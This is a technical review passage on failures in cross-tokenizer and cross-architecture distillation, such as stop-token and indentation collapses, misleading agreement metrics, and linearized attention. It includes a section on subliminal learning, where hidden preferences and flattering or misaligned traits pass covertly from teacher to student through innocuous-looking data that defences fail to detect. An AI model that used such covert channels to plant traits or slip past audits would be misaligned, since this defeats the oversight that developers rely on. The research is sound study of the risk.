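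The run used the cheapest form of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores only the token the student sampled. Call that score, a difference in log probabilities, the advantage A. Let p be the student's probability for the token and η the learning rate. If the logits at this position can move freely, one training step changes the sampled token's logit by ηA(1 − p) and the logit of every other token b by −ηA·π(b), where π(b) is the student's probability for b. Converted back into probabilities, the change in p is approximately

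Δp = η · A · p · [ (1 − p)² + S ]

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other tokens. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, so S lies between 0 and (1 − p)². The size of the change per unit of learning rate therefore lies between |A|p(1 − p)² and twice that. The factor p matters most here, because a token with a probability near zero barely moves, however large its advantage.

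For a token c that the student did not sample, the change is η · A · π(c) · [‖π‖² − p − π(c)], where ‖π‖² is the sum of all the squared probabilities. This also shrinks to nothing as π(c) approaches zero. Suppose the student has finished an answer and samples its own stop token, with an advantage of −20:

| Next token | Student's probability | Change per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student's stop token (sampled) | 0.90 | −0.274 |
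| "So" | 0.06 | +0.174 |
| Line break | 0.04 | +0.100 |
| Teacher's stop token | 0.000001 | +0.0000017 |

The student unlearns its own stop token without learning to use the teacher's. Almost all the probability its stop token loses goes to "So" and the line break, both of which continue the text. The teacher's stop token gains about 100,000 times less than "So". If the student sampled the teacher's stop token, it would get a positive advantage of about 14, but that happens once in a million attempts, and even then the token's probability would rise by less than 0.00003 per unit of learning rate.

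Scoring more tokens at each position does not solve this. The full reverse KL is the average of these sampled updates, so it still scales each token's update by the student's probability. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the run with a reverse KL over 16 top tokens, the average response grew from 1,200 to 4,100 tokens, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 100%. Forward KL instead raises the logit of a token the student underweights at a rate set by the teacher's probability, so the update stays large even when the student's probability is close to zero.

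A real model also shares its parameters across positions, so an update at one position changes the predictions at others. Zhang and colleagues found that a sampled token's probability moved in the direction of its own advantage only about half the time. When they included just one position in the update, it nearly always did. They then measured how strongly each of 200 selected positions affected the rest, using the same student with a different teacher, JustRL-1.5B. At step 100, the stop token had an advantage of −22.53, which means the student gave it about six billion times the teacher's probability. That position accounted for 31.81% of all the influence between positions, and the next largest for 10.09%. The stop token's share was only 2.83% at step 10, and it was not among the top ten at step 50, although they had made sure to include a stop position each time.

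In the run with Qwen3-8B, responses grew longer and more repetitive until almost none finished within the limit. Either of two small changes prevented this. One treated the student's stop token as the teacher's when computing the advantage. The other left the mismatch in place but masked the gradient wherever the student had sampled a stop token.

| Run | Responses that hit the limit | Average length in validation | Top-token overlap |
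|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 7,234 tokens | 0.988 |
| Stop tokens aligned | 25% | 3,939 tokens | 0.989 |
| Stop-token gradient masked | 25% | 3,761 tokens | about 0.99 |

With the mask, the student got no feedback on its choice of stop token, yet it did as well as with correct feedback. The false penalty therefore caused the damage, not the lack of a useful signal.

A teacher and student with different tokenizers need a similar correction. A stop token stands for no text, so a method that matches text can't match it. If software spells the stop token out as ordinary characters, the teacher gives those characters almost no probability, which again discourages the student from stopping. BPM, the byte-matching method of Wang and colleagues, adds up the teacher's probability on all its stop tokens and assigns the total to the stop token the student used. BPM also trains that position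 with forward KL, because the gradient of its default divergence vanishes once the student's probability of stopping has collapsed.

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, BPM cut the share of responses that hit the length limit on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 97% to 34%. With the other methods, the share was between 49% and 62%. Correct matching also passes on a teacher's flaws. MiniMax-M2.7 hit the limit on 55% of its responses to another competition, HMMT 2026, and its students hit it on more than 60%.

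### Spaces mistaken for indentation

BPM's own precision caused the second collapse, which appeared when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B with GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher. The student's programs improved during the first pass through the data, but in the second, starting at step 113 of 156, their pass rate fell from 49% to 9%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed level.

The fault was in the indentation, which Python uses to decide which block of code a line belongs to. Tokenizers group spaces differently, so a four-space token may be a complete indent for one model and the first half of an eight-space indent for another. BPM translated the teacher's probabilities for these tokens into the student's vocabulary, and training treated the result as a preference about how far to indent. On average, the target gave 73% of its probability to the whitespace token the student had written,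 but at a quarter of these positions it gave less than half. Training therefore pushed the student towards other amounts of space for reasons unrelated to the program.

A program with the wrong indentation can still be valid Python. If the line that returns a total is indented one level too far, it ends up inside the loop that computes the total, and the program runs without an error but returns after the first item. Wang and colleagues found that the failing code remained syntactically valid while block-level indentation errors rose to 84%.

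The programs examined averaged 22.5 indented positions. If each position independently went wrong 7% of the time and any error made the program fail, only about a fifth of the programs that would otherwise have passed would still pass. That alone would lower a pass rate of 49% to about 10%.

Wang and colleagues fixed this by leaving out every position where the student's token contained only spaces or tabs. This mask covered about 3.5% of the aligned positions in the code examples, and the otherwise identical run ended with no block-level indentation errors. To check whether training on slightly less data could explain the improvement, they instead masked the same number of random non-whitespace positions in each response, and the run still collapsed. The share of correct programs in the training text ended at an average of 0.17 with the whitespace mask, 0.11 with the random mask, and less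 than 0.06 with no mask. The random mask may have softened the decline a little, or its difference from no mask may be ordinary variation between runs.

The other methods compared, SimCT, ULD and GOLD, showed no similar collapse on the same data. None of them gives the student a byte-exact target. Their coarser interfaces transfer less of the teacher's signal, but here some of what they left out was harmful.

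### Measures that improve as the student fails

Developers often monitor distillation by measuring how closely the student agrees with the teacher. Zhang and colleagues took the 16 most likely tokens from each model at every position, kept the tokens that appeared on both lists, and added up the teacher's probability on them. This overlap was nearly the same in the collapsed run (0.988) and the repaired one (0.989).

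One reason is that a response of 4,000 tokens has only one stop position, so even total disagreement there lowers the average by just 0.00025. The other reason is that the teacher tends to predict more repetition once the student starts repeating itself. The teacher predicts each token from the text the student has already written, and after a sentence has appeared ten times, an eleventh is a good prediction. Zhang and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's responses from different points. The teacher rarely repeated itself when it started from the original question, but often did when it started close to the student's first repeated paragraph.

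*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model that wrote "You are a helpful assistant" over and over. Within that loop, the student's and teacher's most likely tokens agreed at every position, and the median KL divergence between the two models fell to 0.0004 nats. In controlled tests, sixteen repetitions of a phrase reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. When given loops from real student responses, the teacher continued them in 93% of cases. The loss is therefore close to zero in the text that most needs correcting. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher first writes an improved version of the student's response, and the student learns from that version instead of being scored on its original text.

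Agreement is also a poor guide to which positions are worth training on. When Yu and colleagues trained a student only on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most, its average score rose from 6.87 to 7.18. Training on the 20% where the models disagreed most raised it to 14.58.

Wang and colleagues compared several measures of closeness on students of GLM-Z1-9B. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, so a lower figure means that the model finds the text more predictable. It can run in either direction, with the teacher reading the student's text or the student reading the teacher's:

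| Student | Benchmark average | Teacher's bits per byte on student's text | Student's bits per byte on teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 0.449 | 0.242 |
| SimCT | 26.3 | 0.155 | 0.248 |
| ULD | 34.2 | 0.231 | 0.241 |
| GOLD | 33.0 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| BPM (default divergence) | 38.6 | 0.250 | 0.237 |

SimCT's student was the most collapsed of the four, but it scored best by a wide margin on the teacher's bits per byte because its text repeated itself and was easy to predict. It also came first when Wang and colleagues checked how often the two models' most likely tokens began with the same byte. The collapse did show in the student's bits per byte on text the teacher had written, which a student can't improve by writing repetitive text of its own. By this measure, SimCT's student had become worse than it was before training.

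That measure is better for detecting a collapse than for ranking healthy students. GOLD and BPM differ by only 0.001 in the table, although their benchmark averages are more than five points apart. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the teacher, the student trained with BPM and forward KL had the highest benchmark average but the worst figure, 0.295 compared with 0.282 before training. The students of the older methods had barely trained with this teacher, so their figures had hardly changed.

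Ordinary checks would have caught both collapses. The stop-token failure was visible in response length and the share of unfinished answers. The whitespace failure showed up when the experimenters ran the programs and evaluated code separately from mathematics, though a syntax check would have missed it.

### Chat templates

A chat template turns a conversation into the single text a language model reads, adding markers for who is speaking, where each turn ends and sometimes where private reasoning begins. Two models can share a tokenizer and still use different templates. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that the KL divergence can then compare the wrong positions without any error message. Suppose the teacher's template adds a system message of 20 tokens that the student's does not. If the software pairs tokens by their place in the full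 text, it compares each of the student's predictions with one the teacher made 20 tokens earlier in the response, which produces misassigned signal at every position.

Verma advises rendering the conversation once and giving both models the identical text. Work on models from different families instead uses each model's own template. *SimpleOPD* (2026), which is not the shared-token baseline of the same name, rebuilds the conversation in the teacher's template and then appends the student's response. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) never translates template markers from one tokenizer to the other. It removes the student's stop token before passing the response to the teacher, then adds the teacher's own stop token so that the response is still marked as finished.

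Using one shared text is simplest when both models already know the format. Separate templates avoid giving the teacher markers it wasn't trained on, but the software must then find where the response begins in each text and compare only from there. Verma writes from practical experience and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of a template, so it is unclear how much a typical mismatch reduces accuracy.

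### Which mismatches do harm

To find out whether any persistent mismatch causes a collapse, Zhang and colleagues deliberately created some. They started from the run with aligned stop tokens and chose five ordinary tokens, including "The", "So" and the "###" that opens a heading. In each of five runs, they set the teacher's log probability for one of these tokens to −10 whenever the student used it. Each time, the student stopped using the token. One token fell from 1.8% of the generated text to 0.02%. Accuracy dropped slightly, and no run collapsed.

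The student could withstand these penalties because the teacher accepted other wordings that did the same job, such as "Therefore" instead of "So" at the start of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a mismatch becomes harmful when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on a token that the student cannot produce and the response needs. The control leaves some doubt about whether the size of the penalty also matters, since −10 is much milder than the −22.53 they measured at a stop token. A stronger penalty on "So" might have done more damage through its effect on other positions.

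The whitespace collapse fits only part of that rule. The student could produce all the tokens involved, and the teacher was not certain of any one of them. But no other token would do, because changing a line's indent changes the program. In both collapses, the false signal fell on a token whose exact choice decided whether the output worked.

Some mismatches make the student worse without causing training to collapse. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student and teacher that split the tag for opening a line of reasoning into different tokens. The student's first token is a lone angle bracket, to which the teacher assigns a low probability even though it would have written the same tag. In the paper's experiment, the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's starting model. Masking problematic special tokens raised the student's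 average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7.

Most of that gain came from AIME 2024, a test with only 30 problems, where the score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, or from three correct answers to eight. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by less than two points or not at all. The mask made almost no difference (41.7 without it and 41.5 with it) when Fu and colleagues compared the teacher and student over a set of the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the single token the student had sampled.

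A developer can find many of the risky tokens before training. Each model's configuration files list its stop tokens, and Wang and colleagues build their whitespace mask from the student's tokenizer alone. But neither the configuration files nor the tokenizer shows which tokens a task depends on. For example, spaces affect whether a Python program works but make no difference to most mathematical answers.

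## Distillation between different architectures and model families

The repairs described so far compare two models' outputs. A developer can also train the student's internal activations to resemble the teacher's, which gives the student feedback at every layer instead of only at the last one. This works best when the two models have the same architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that turns an input into an output. If the architectures differ, a layer in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

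### Matching features

Researchers call a layer's activations its features, and this kind of training feature matching. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *One-for-All*, write the loss as

loss = Σᵢ ‖ Tᵢ − ψ(Sᵢ) ‖

where Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the teacher's and student's features at layer i for the same input. The map ψ, which trains along with the student, converts the student's features to the teacher's size. If the teacher's layer produces 512 numbers and the student's produces 256, ψ can bridge the difference. But it cannot help much if the two layers do different jobs.

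In distillation between a convolutional network and a vision transformer, the two models' layers may not correspond. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine distant patches from the first layer. Hao and colleagues measured how similarly the layers of several networks represent the same images. Networks of the same kind had similar features at similar depths. The features of MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, resembled only those of a vision transformer's shallower layers, so the transformer's deeper layers had no counterpart in MobileNetV2.

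They then trained students on two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ConvNeXt-T and ResNet50 are convolutional, Swin-P and DeiT-T are transformers, and ResMLP-S12 uses neither convolutions nor attention. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Teacher and student | Benchmark | No teacher | Feature matching | Output matching | One-for-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
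| ConvNeXt-T to Swin-P | CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 24.1 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T to ResMLP-S12 | CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 45.5 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T to DeiT-T | ImageNet | 72.2 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet50 to DeiT-T | ImageNet | 72.2 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 76.6 |

In the first three rows, learning from the teacher's outputs helped the student but matching its features hurt, so the problem was the feature comparison rather than the teacher. The last row shows the opposite. Hao and colleagues suspect that ResNet50's filters pick up local texture that a student loses when it cuts the image into patches.

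Their own method, One-for-All, attaches small classifiers to several of the student's layers and trains each to match the teacher's final probabilities. These probabilities are comparable across architectures because "truck" means the same thing in each. The developer removes the classifiers after training. When DeiT-T taught the convolutional ResNet18, supervising only the last layer gave 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and using four of these classifiers raised it to 71.3%. The table's figure for ResNet50 teaching DeiT-T comes from combining One-for-All with feature matching.

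A more accurate teacher from another family can still produce a worse student. ResNet18 reached 72.1% when distilled from ResNet34, a related teacher that scores 73.3%, but 71.9% when distilled from Swin-T, which scores 81.4%. A larger student, ResNet50, did better with a vision transformer as its teacher (81.3%) than with a bigger network from its own family (80.6%), though the transformer was also the more accurate teacher.

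### Turning transformers into recurrent models

Language models raise the same problem when developers convert a transformer into a cheaper model. A transformer's attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has read. At each new token it compares a query with all the stored keys and retrieves a mixture of the values. This record is exact, but it grows with the text. A linear-attention layer instead adds each pair to a table of fixed size, called the state:

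Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

A query q then retrieves Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ. Suppose the state holds two pairs whose keys have length 1. If the keys are perpendicular, a query equal to the first key returns exactly v₁, but if their dot product is 0.3, it returns v₁ + 0.3v₂. A state can hold only a limited number of perpendicular keys, so this interference grows as the text gets longer. Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet reduce it by letting old contents fade and by overwriting the value stored under a similar key.

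In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) converted two 36-layer transformers, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, into hybrids. They kept every fourth attention layer, replaced the other 27 with Gated DeltaNet, and copied everything else from the original model, which served as the teacher. At a length of 128,000 tokens, the hybrids need about a quarter of the memory that the originals do.

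Every new layer in this design has an obvious counterpart in the layer it replaced, so feature matching becomes useful again. The experimenters first trained each new layer on 100 million tokens to reproduce the activations of the layer it replaced. They then trained the whole student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 900 million tokens of fixed text. Finally, they used on-policy distillation on 2 billion tokens. The limit on the student's response length started at 512 tokens and doubled each time the divergence stopped falling, up to about 32,000.

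| Test | Qwen3-4B | Its student | MiMo-7B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |

The retrieval tests measure whether a model can find facts hidden in long texts. Both students matched their teachers on average, but MiMo's student scored 83.8% to its teacher's 92.8% when it had to pick one fact from among similar ones in the longest texts. The gap between students and teachers was largest in competition mathematics, where scores were still improving when training ended, so more training might close part of it. On common-sense questions, the students reached 87% and 94% of their teachers' scores.

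Earlier conversions had mostly lost retrieval. Raje and colleagues found that QRWKV6-7B scored 0.1%, compared with 100% for its teacher. HypeNet-5B, another hybrid made from Qwen3-4B, scored 58.0%. Such models can do well on short multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested them only on those questions would miss the loss.

The new students still have nine attention layers, which may do much of the retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) identifies the attention heads (the separate lookups within a layer) that carry out retrieval, keeps them and converts the rest into recurrent heads. The recurrent part can then be much smaller with little loss, although a few of its heads still affect retrieval.

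### Badly taught or unable to learn

If a converted model can't recall what it has read, either its training failed to teach the skill or its architecture can't support it. Experimenters can distinguish these causes by changing only the training.

Raje and colleagues did this for reasoning. They took the Qwen student before its last stage and trained copies on 400 million tokens in three ways. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on its own responses scored 33.3%, the one trained on the teacher's responses 17.5%, and the one trained on text from the dataset 17.1%. All three had the same architecture, so the 16-point difference came from the training method. Raje and colleagues attribute it to how errors persist in a recurrent model. A wrong token changes the state that every later prediction depends on, and a student trained on fixed texts never sees how to recover.

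In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) separated the two causes in the case of recall, using models they trained from scratch. They gave small models a list of random key–value pairs and then asked for the value for each key. The number of correct answers grew in proportion to the size of the state, at roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in it. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. Using a slightly lower ratio for a larger vocabulary, they predicted that one layer of a language model could hold about 3,600 pairs. When they trained such a layer on 4,096 pairs, it recovered 3,442.

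A language model built from these layers and trained on ordinary text fell far short of that. After reading a passage of 4,096 tokens, it predicted each token of a copy with about 50% accuracy, roughly what it scored without having read the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, it reached 99.8% with the same architecture and state size, so ordinary training had left the capacity unused.

One likely reason is that recall too rarely helps a model predict ordinary text. Only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. Training only on copying, one possible remedy, reduced the model's accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%. They therefore tried a milder remedy in the last fifth of ordinary training, repeating some sentences within the training text and giving extra weight to tokens that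 the model predicted better with a long context. This raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 points but made general language modelling somewhat worse. When the changes applied throughout training, the strongest linear model reached 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of an ordinary transformer.

The extra weight applies only where the model already benefits from the longer context, so a distant cue that the model hasn't learned to use gets no additional emphasis. The student failed to learn from a stop token it almost never produced for a similar reason.

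Fixed capacity is still a limit, and no amount of training will make a layer that can hold about 3,600 random pairs hold 36,000. Natural text is easier to store because much of it is predictable. After further training on longer passages, the copying model was 98% accurate at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768.

### Preferences carried by numbers

A student can also pick up things from a teacher that nobody meant to pass on, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is given an instruction saying that it loves cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains something other than numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists.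 It may then name cats much more often when asked for its favourite animal. In one of the paper's experiments with wolves, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that began from different random weights, and they proved a theorem that seemed to explain why. The theorem, as Chauhan and Shah (2026) state it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, is that if teacher and student share an initialisation (the random weights a network has before training), one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, on average.

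A simplified version of the argument shows where the shared start matters:

1. Both models have the weights θ. The teacher takes a small step εd, where d is the direction in weight space that most quickly strengthens the preference.
2. On any input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about εJd. The matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output, and it is the same for both models because they started at the same point.
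3. The student takes a small step to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. With a learning rate η, its weights move by ηεJᵀJd.
4. The dot product of this movement with d is ηε‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the preference, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whatever the inputs were.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its liking for cats rises with a alone, and its number output rises by 0.6 per unit of a and 0.8 per unit of b. Raising the teacher's a by one unit increases its liking for cats and raises its number output by 0.6. If a student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training it to match that output moves its weights in proportion to 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.36, 0.48). Its a rises, so its liking for cats does too. Now suppose the student starts from different weights, where its number output falls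 by 0.6 per unit of a. Training on the same numbers then moves its weights in proportion to (−0.36, 0.48), so its liking for cats falls even though the teacher's rose.

The theorem covers a single step. To test whether the effect lasts, Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used Cloud and colleagues' experiment with a small image classifier. The network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and the student trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's spare outputs. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates were almost perpendicular to those that would have taught it digits directly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the small overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When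 Kitkana and Arora removed that overlap, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

Chauhan and Shah used the same kind of network to show that a student can fail to learn from a teacher whose weights have moved too far from their common starting point. When they raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the teacher still classified about 95% of digits correctly, but the student's accuracy fell from 50% to 10%. The teacher's spare outputs still carried 1.79 bits of information about the digits, compared with 1.84 in a setting where transfer worked, but the student could no longer use that information.

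*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. Instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred.

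The vector affects answers about animals in a meaningful way, but its effect on numbers is arbitrary and depends on the particular model. A copy of the teacher can reproduce the number pattern by learning the vector, but another model would need a different change. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model's cat vector helped it predict numbers it had written under the cat instruction, and the same held for other traits. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made the transfer stronger, which supports the idea that arbitrary connections are involved.

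Even when teacher and student are copies of one model, the student often gains a different preference more strongly than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found this in 75% of cases. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald".

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of detail in images. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL, which reads text and images, on number lists alone. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's trait. An image generator that used a cat student to read its prompts also drew more cats, with a rise of 8.9 percentage points on one prompt, but colours and art styles barely changed. Students of a teacher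 told to hate cats produced more cats too, so mainly the topic transferred. The signal crossed from text to images, but it did not have to cross between models, because teacher and student shared a base model. That model processes text and images with the same layers.

### Transfer between different models

The theorem gives conditions under which transfer must happen, but leaves open whether it can happen without them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models that exist in many closely controlled versions. This let them change the initialisation, the order of the training data, or both, while keeping everything else the same. They trained students, under many different settings, on number lists written by teachers with an animal preference, and trained control students on lists from teachers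 without the preference.

The table shows how many Pythia students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initialisation, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 points |
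| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are far above chance. Transfer also appeared between OLMo models with different initialisations and training corpora, between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo. Transfer therefore doesn't require models to share an initialisation, training corpus, size or family. But the effect was much stronger between similar models, which helps explain why smaller experiments found no transfer between different models.

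It is less clear how the preference transfers, but the frequencies of the numbers may carry some of it. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often each number occurred. Between copies of the same Pythia model, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo. A student would still have to connect those frequencies with an animal. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the output layers of models trained on similar data relate words in similar ways, which would give separate models some of the same accidental links.

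On-policy distillation can transfer a preference more directly. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text while a teacher that preferred bears supplied next-token probabilities. The students picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families, which were compared only on the tokens their tokenizers shared. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the token "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss almost eliminated the transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of this signal is ordinary supervision about animals that a search of the text would miss.

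Traits pass between different models more easily through richer text than through numbers. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Andrew Draganov and colleagues passed biases between model families through a dataset of concise answers, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts used a method that selects existing examples of human preferences that fit a hidden instruction. The selected examples made student models flattering or misaligned, even when a different model had chosen them.

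Researchers still disagree about when transfer occurs. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, transfer peaked when the addition was of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 13% without it. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser.

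These results may all be right for the models involved. Nief, Blank and their colleagues mostly studied chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the Pythia model had 160 million and no chat training. Many of Tang and colleagues' strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after training long enough to make the student worse at ordinary language. It remains uncertain how much would transfer in a large company's normal training.

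A failed transfer doesn't show that the data are harmless. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that best explained a set of number lists, and recovered the teacher's preferred animal even from lists that had no effect on the student. When they changed how the student trained, for example by updating only its token embeddings, some of those students acquired the preference. As with recall, these students could learn something that they hadn't learned from the usual training.

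A representation gap can therefore filter out unwanted traits as well as useful feedback. A developer worried about a teacher's hidden preferences could choose a student with a different base model, which in the Pythia experiment cut the median gain from 35 points to less than one. But the largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither initialisation nor data order was 61 points, and the filter is weaker still when the student learns from natural text or from the teacher's full probabilities. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* compared eight configurations, and in all of them students with a different base acquired the trait at least as strongly as students that shared the teacher's initialisation, so an auditor could not have treated a different base as evidence of safety.

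## Reward models with a different vocabulary or base model

A reward model usually gives one score to each response from the policy, the model being trained. Software can decode the policy's tokens into text, which the reward model's tokenizer then splits in its own way. Different vocabularies do not make the score less valid, because it applies to the whole text and no token in one vocabulary needs a counterpart in the other.

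A single score for a whole translation loses resolution because it does not indicate which words the policy should change. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) shows two translations that both score 70, although one has several minor errors scattered through it and the other has major errors that could stop a reader from understanding it.

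*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a policy for text that is predictable to an ordinary language model, called the verifier. In the simplest version, the verifier splits the response into its own tokens and averages their log probabilities, so the two models can have different vocabularies. The drawback is that a single score for the whole response rewards or penalizes its correct and incorrect parts together. In one of the paper's examples, a trained policy correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, then falsely added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

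### Mapping scores onto tokens

To give feedback on parts of a response, the verifier's scores have to reach the policy's tokens. Gorbett and Shirazi use characters as the common units. Each policy token t collects the log probabilities of the verifier tokens that overlap it:

score(t) = Σₛ w(t, s) · log p(vₛ)

Here p(vₛ) is the verifier's probability for its token vₛ, and w(t, s) is the share of that token's characters that fall inside t. They illustrate this with "unhappiness", which the policy splits into "un" and "happiness" and the verifier into "unhappi" and "ness". (The paper spells the verifier's first piece "unhappy", which has the same length.) Suppose the verifier's log probabilities are −2.1 and −0.2:

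| Policy's token | Share of "unhappi" | Share of "ness" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "un" | 2/7 × −2.1 = −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| "happiness" | 5/7 × −2.1 = −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Total | −2.1 | −0.2 | −2.3 |

The total equals the verifier's log probability for the whole word, however the policy splits it.

Averaging the overlapping scores would break this. Suppose the policy writes "happiness" as one token, and two verifiers both give the word a log probability of −3, or about 5%. The first verifier has a single token for the word, so the average is −3. The second splits it into "happi" at −2.4 and "ness" at −0.6, so the average is −1.5. With three tokens it would be −1. The policy would then get a higher reward for words that its verifier splits into more tokens, which is an encoding artefact. *SimCT* got better results by averaging, but it used the averages to compare two models' preferences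 among many strings. Here the score itself is the reward, so any distortion affects training directly.

Summing determines the total score but not how to divide it among the tokens. The verifier never scored "un" on its own, so giving it two-sevenths of the score is only a convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model mostly decides on a word at its first token, and the remaining tokens are largely predictable. If the choice of "un" caused a low score, most of the penalty would still go to "happiness". Gorbett and Shirazi also compare each token's score with those at the same position in other responses to the same prompt. The twelfth token may be a long word in one response and a comma in another, so part of the difference reflects how much text each token covers. They describe the per-token version as a heuristic.

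Policy tokens that contain only whitespace, or that overlap no verifier token, get a score of zero and are masked out of training. The mask is essential because a log probability of zero means a probability of one, so without it these tokens would look like the best possible choices. The indentation collapse described above shows the damage a false signal on whitespace can do.

Giving a token a reward of zero is harmless when it means that the overseer has no comment. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to write a critique and list the good and poor phrases in a response. Tokens in good phrases get +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and the rest get 0. In the paper's summarisation experiments, labelling about 30% of the tokens gave a cleaner signal than labelling 70%, which brought in comments on irrelevant details.

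Other methods use whole words as the common units. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) let several policies learn from one another's responses. They add up one model's log probabilities within each word and divide the total equally among the other model's tokens for that word. The method finds words by looking for spaces, so it finds few word boundaries in Chinese or Japanese. Any remaining error grows when the learner computes the ratio of its own probability to its peer's. An error of 0.5 in the log probability changes that ratio by a factor of about 1.65. *CAST* (2026) also spreads a teacher's scores evenly over matched student tokens, but then groups the tokens into chunks of six by default, which again loses some resolution.

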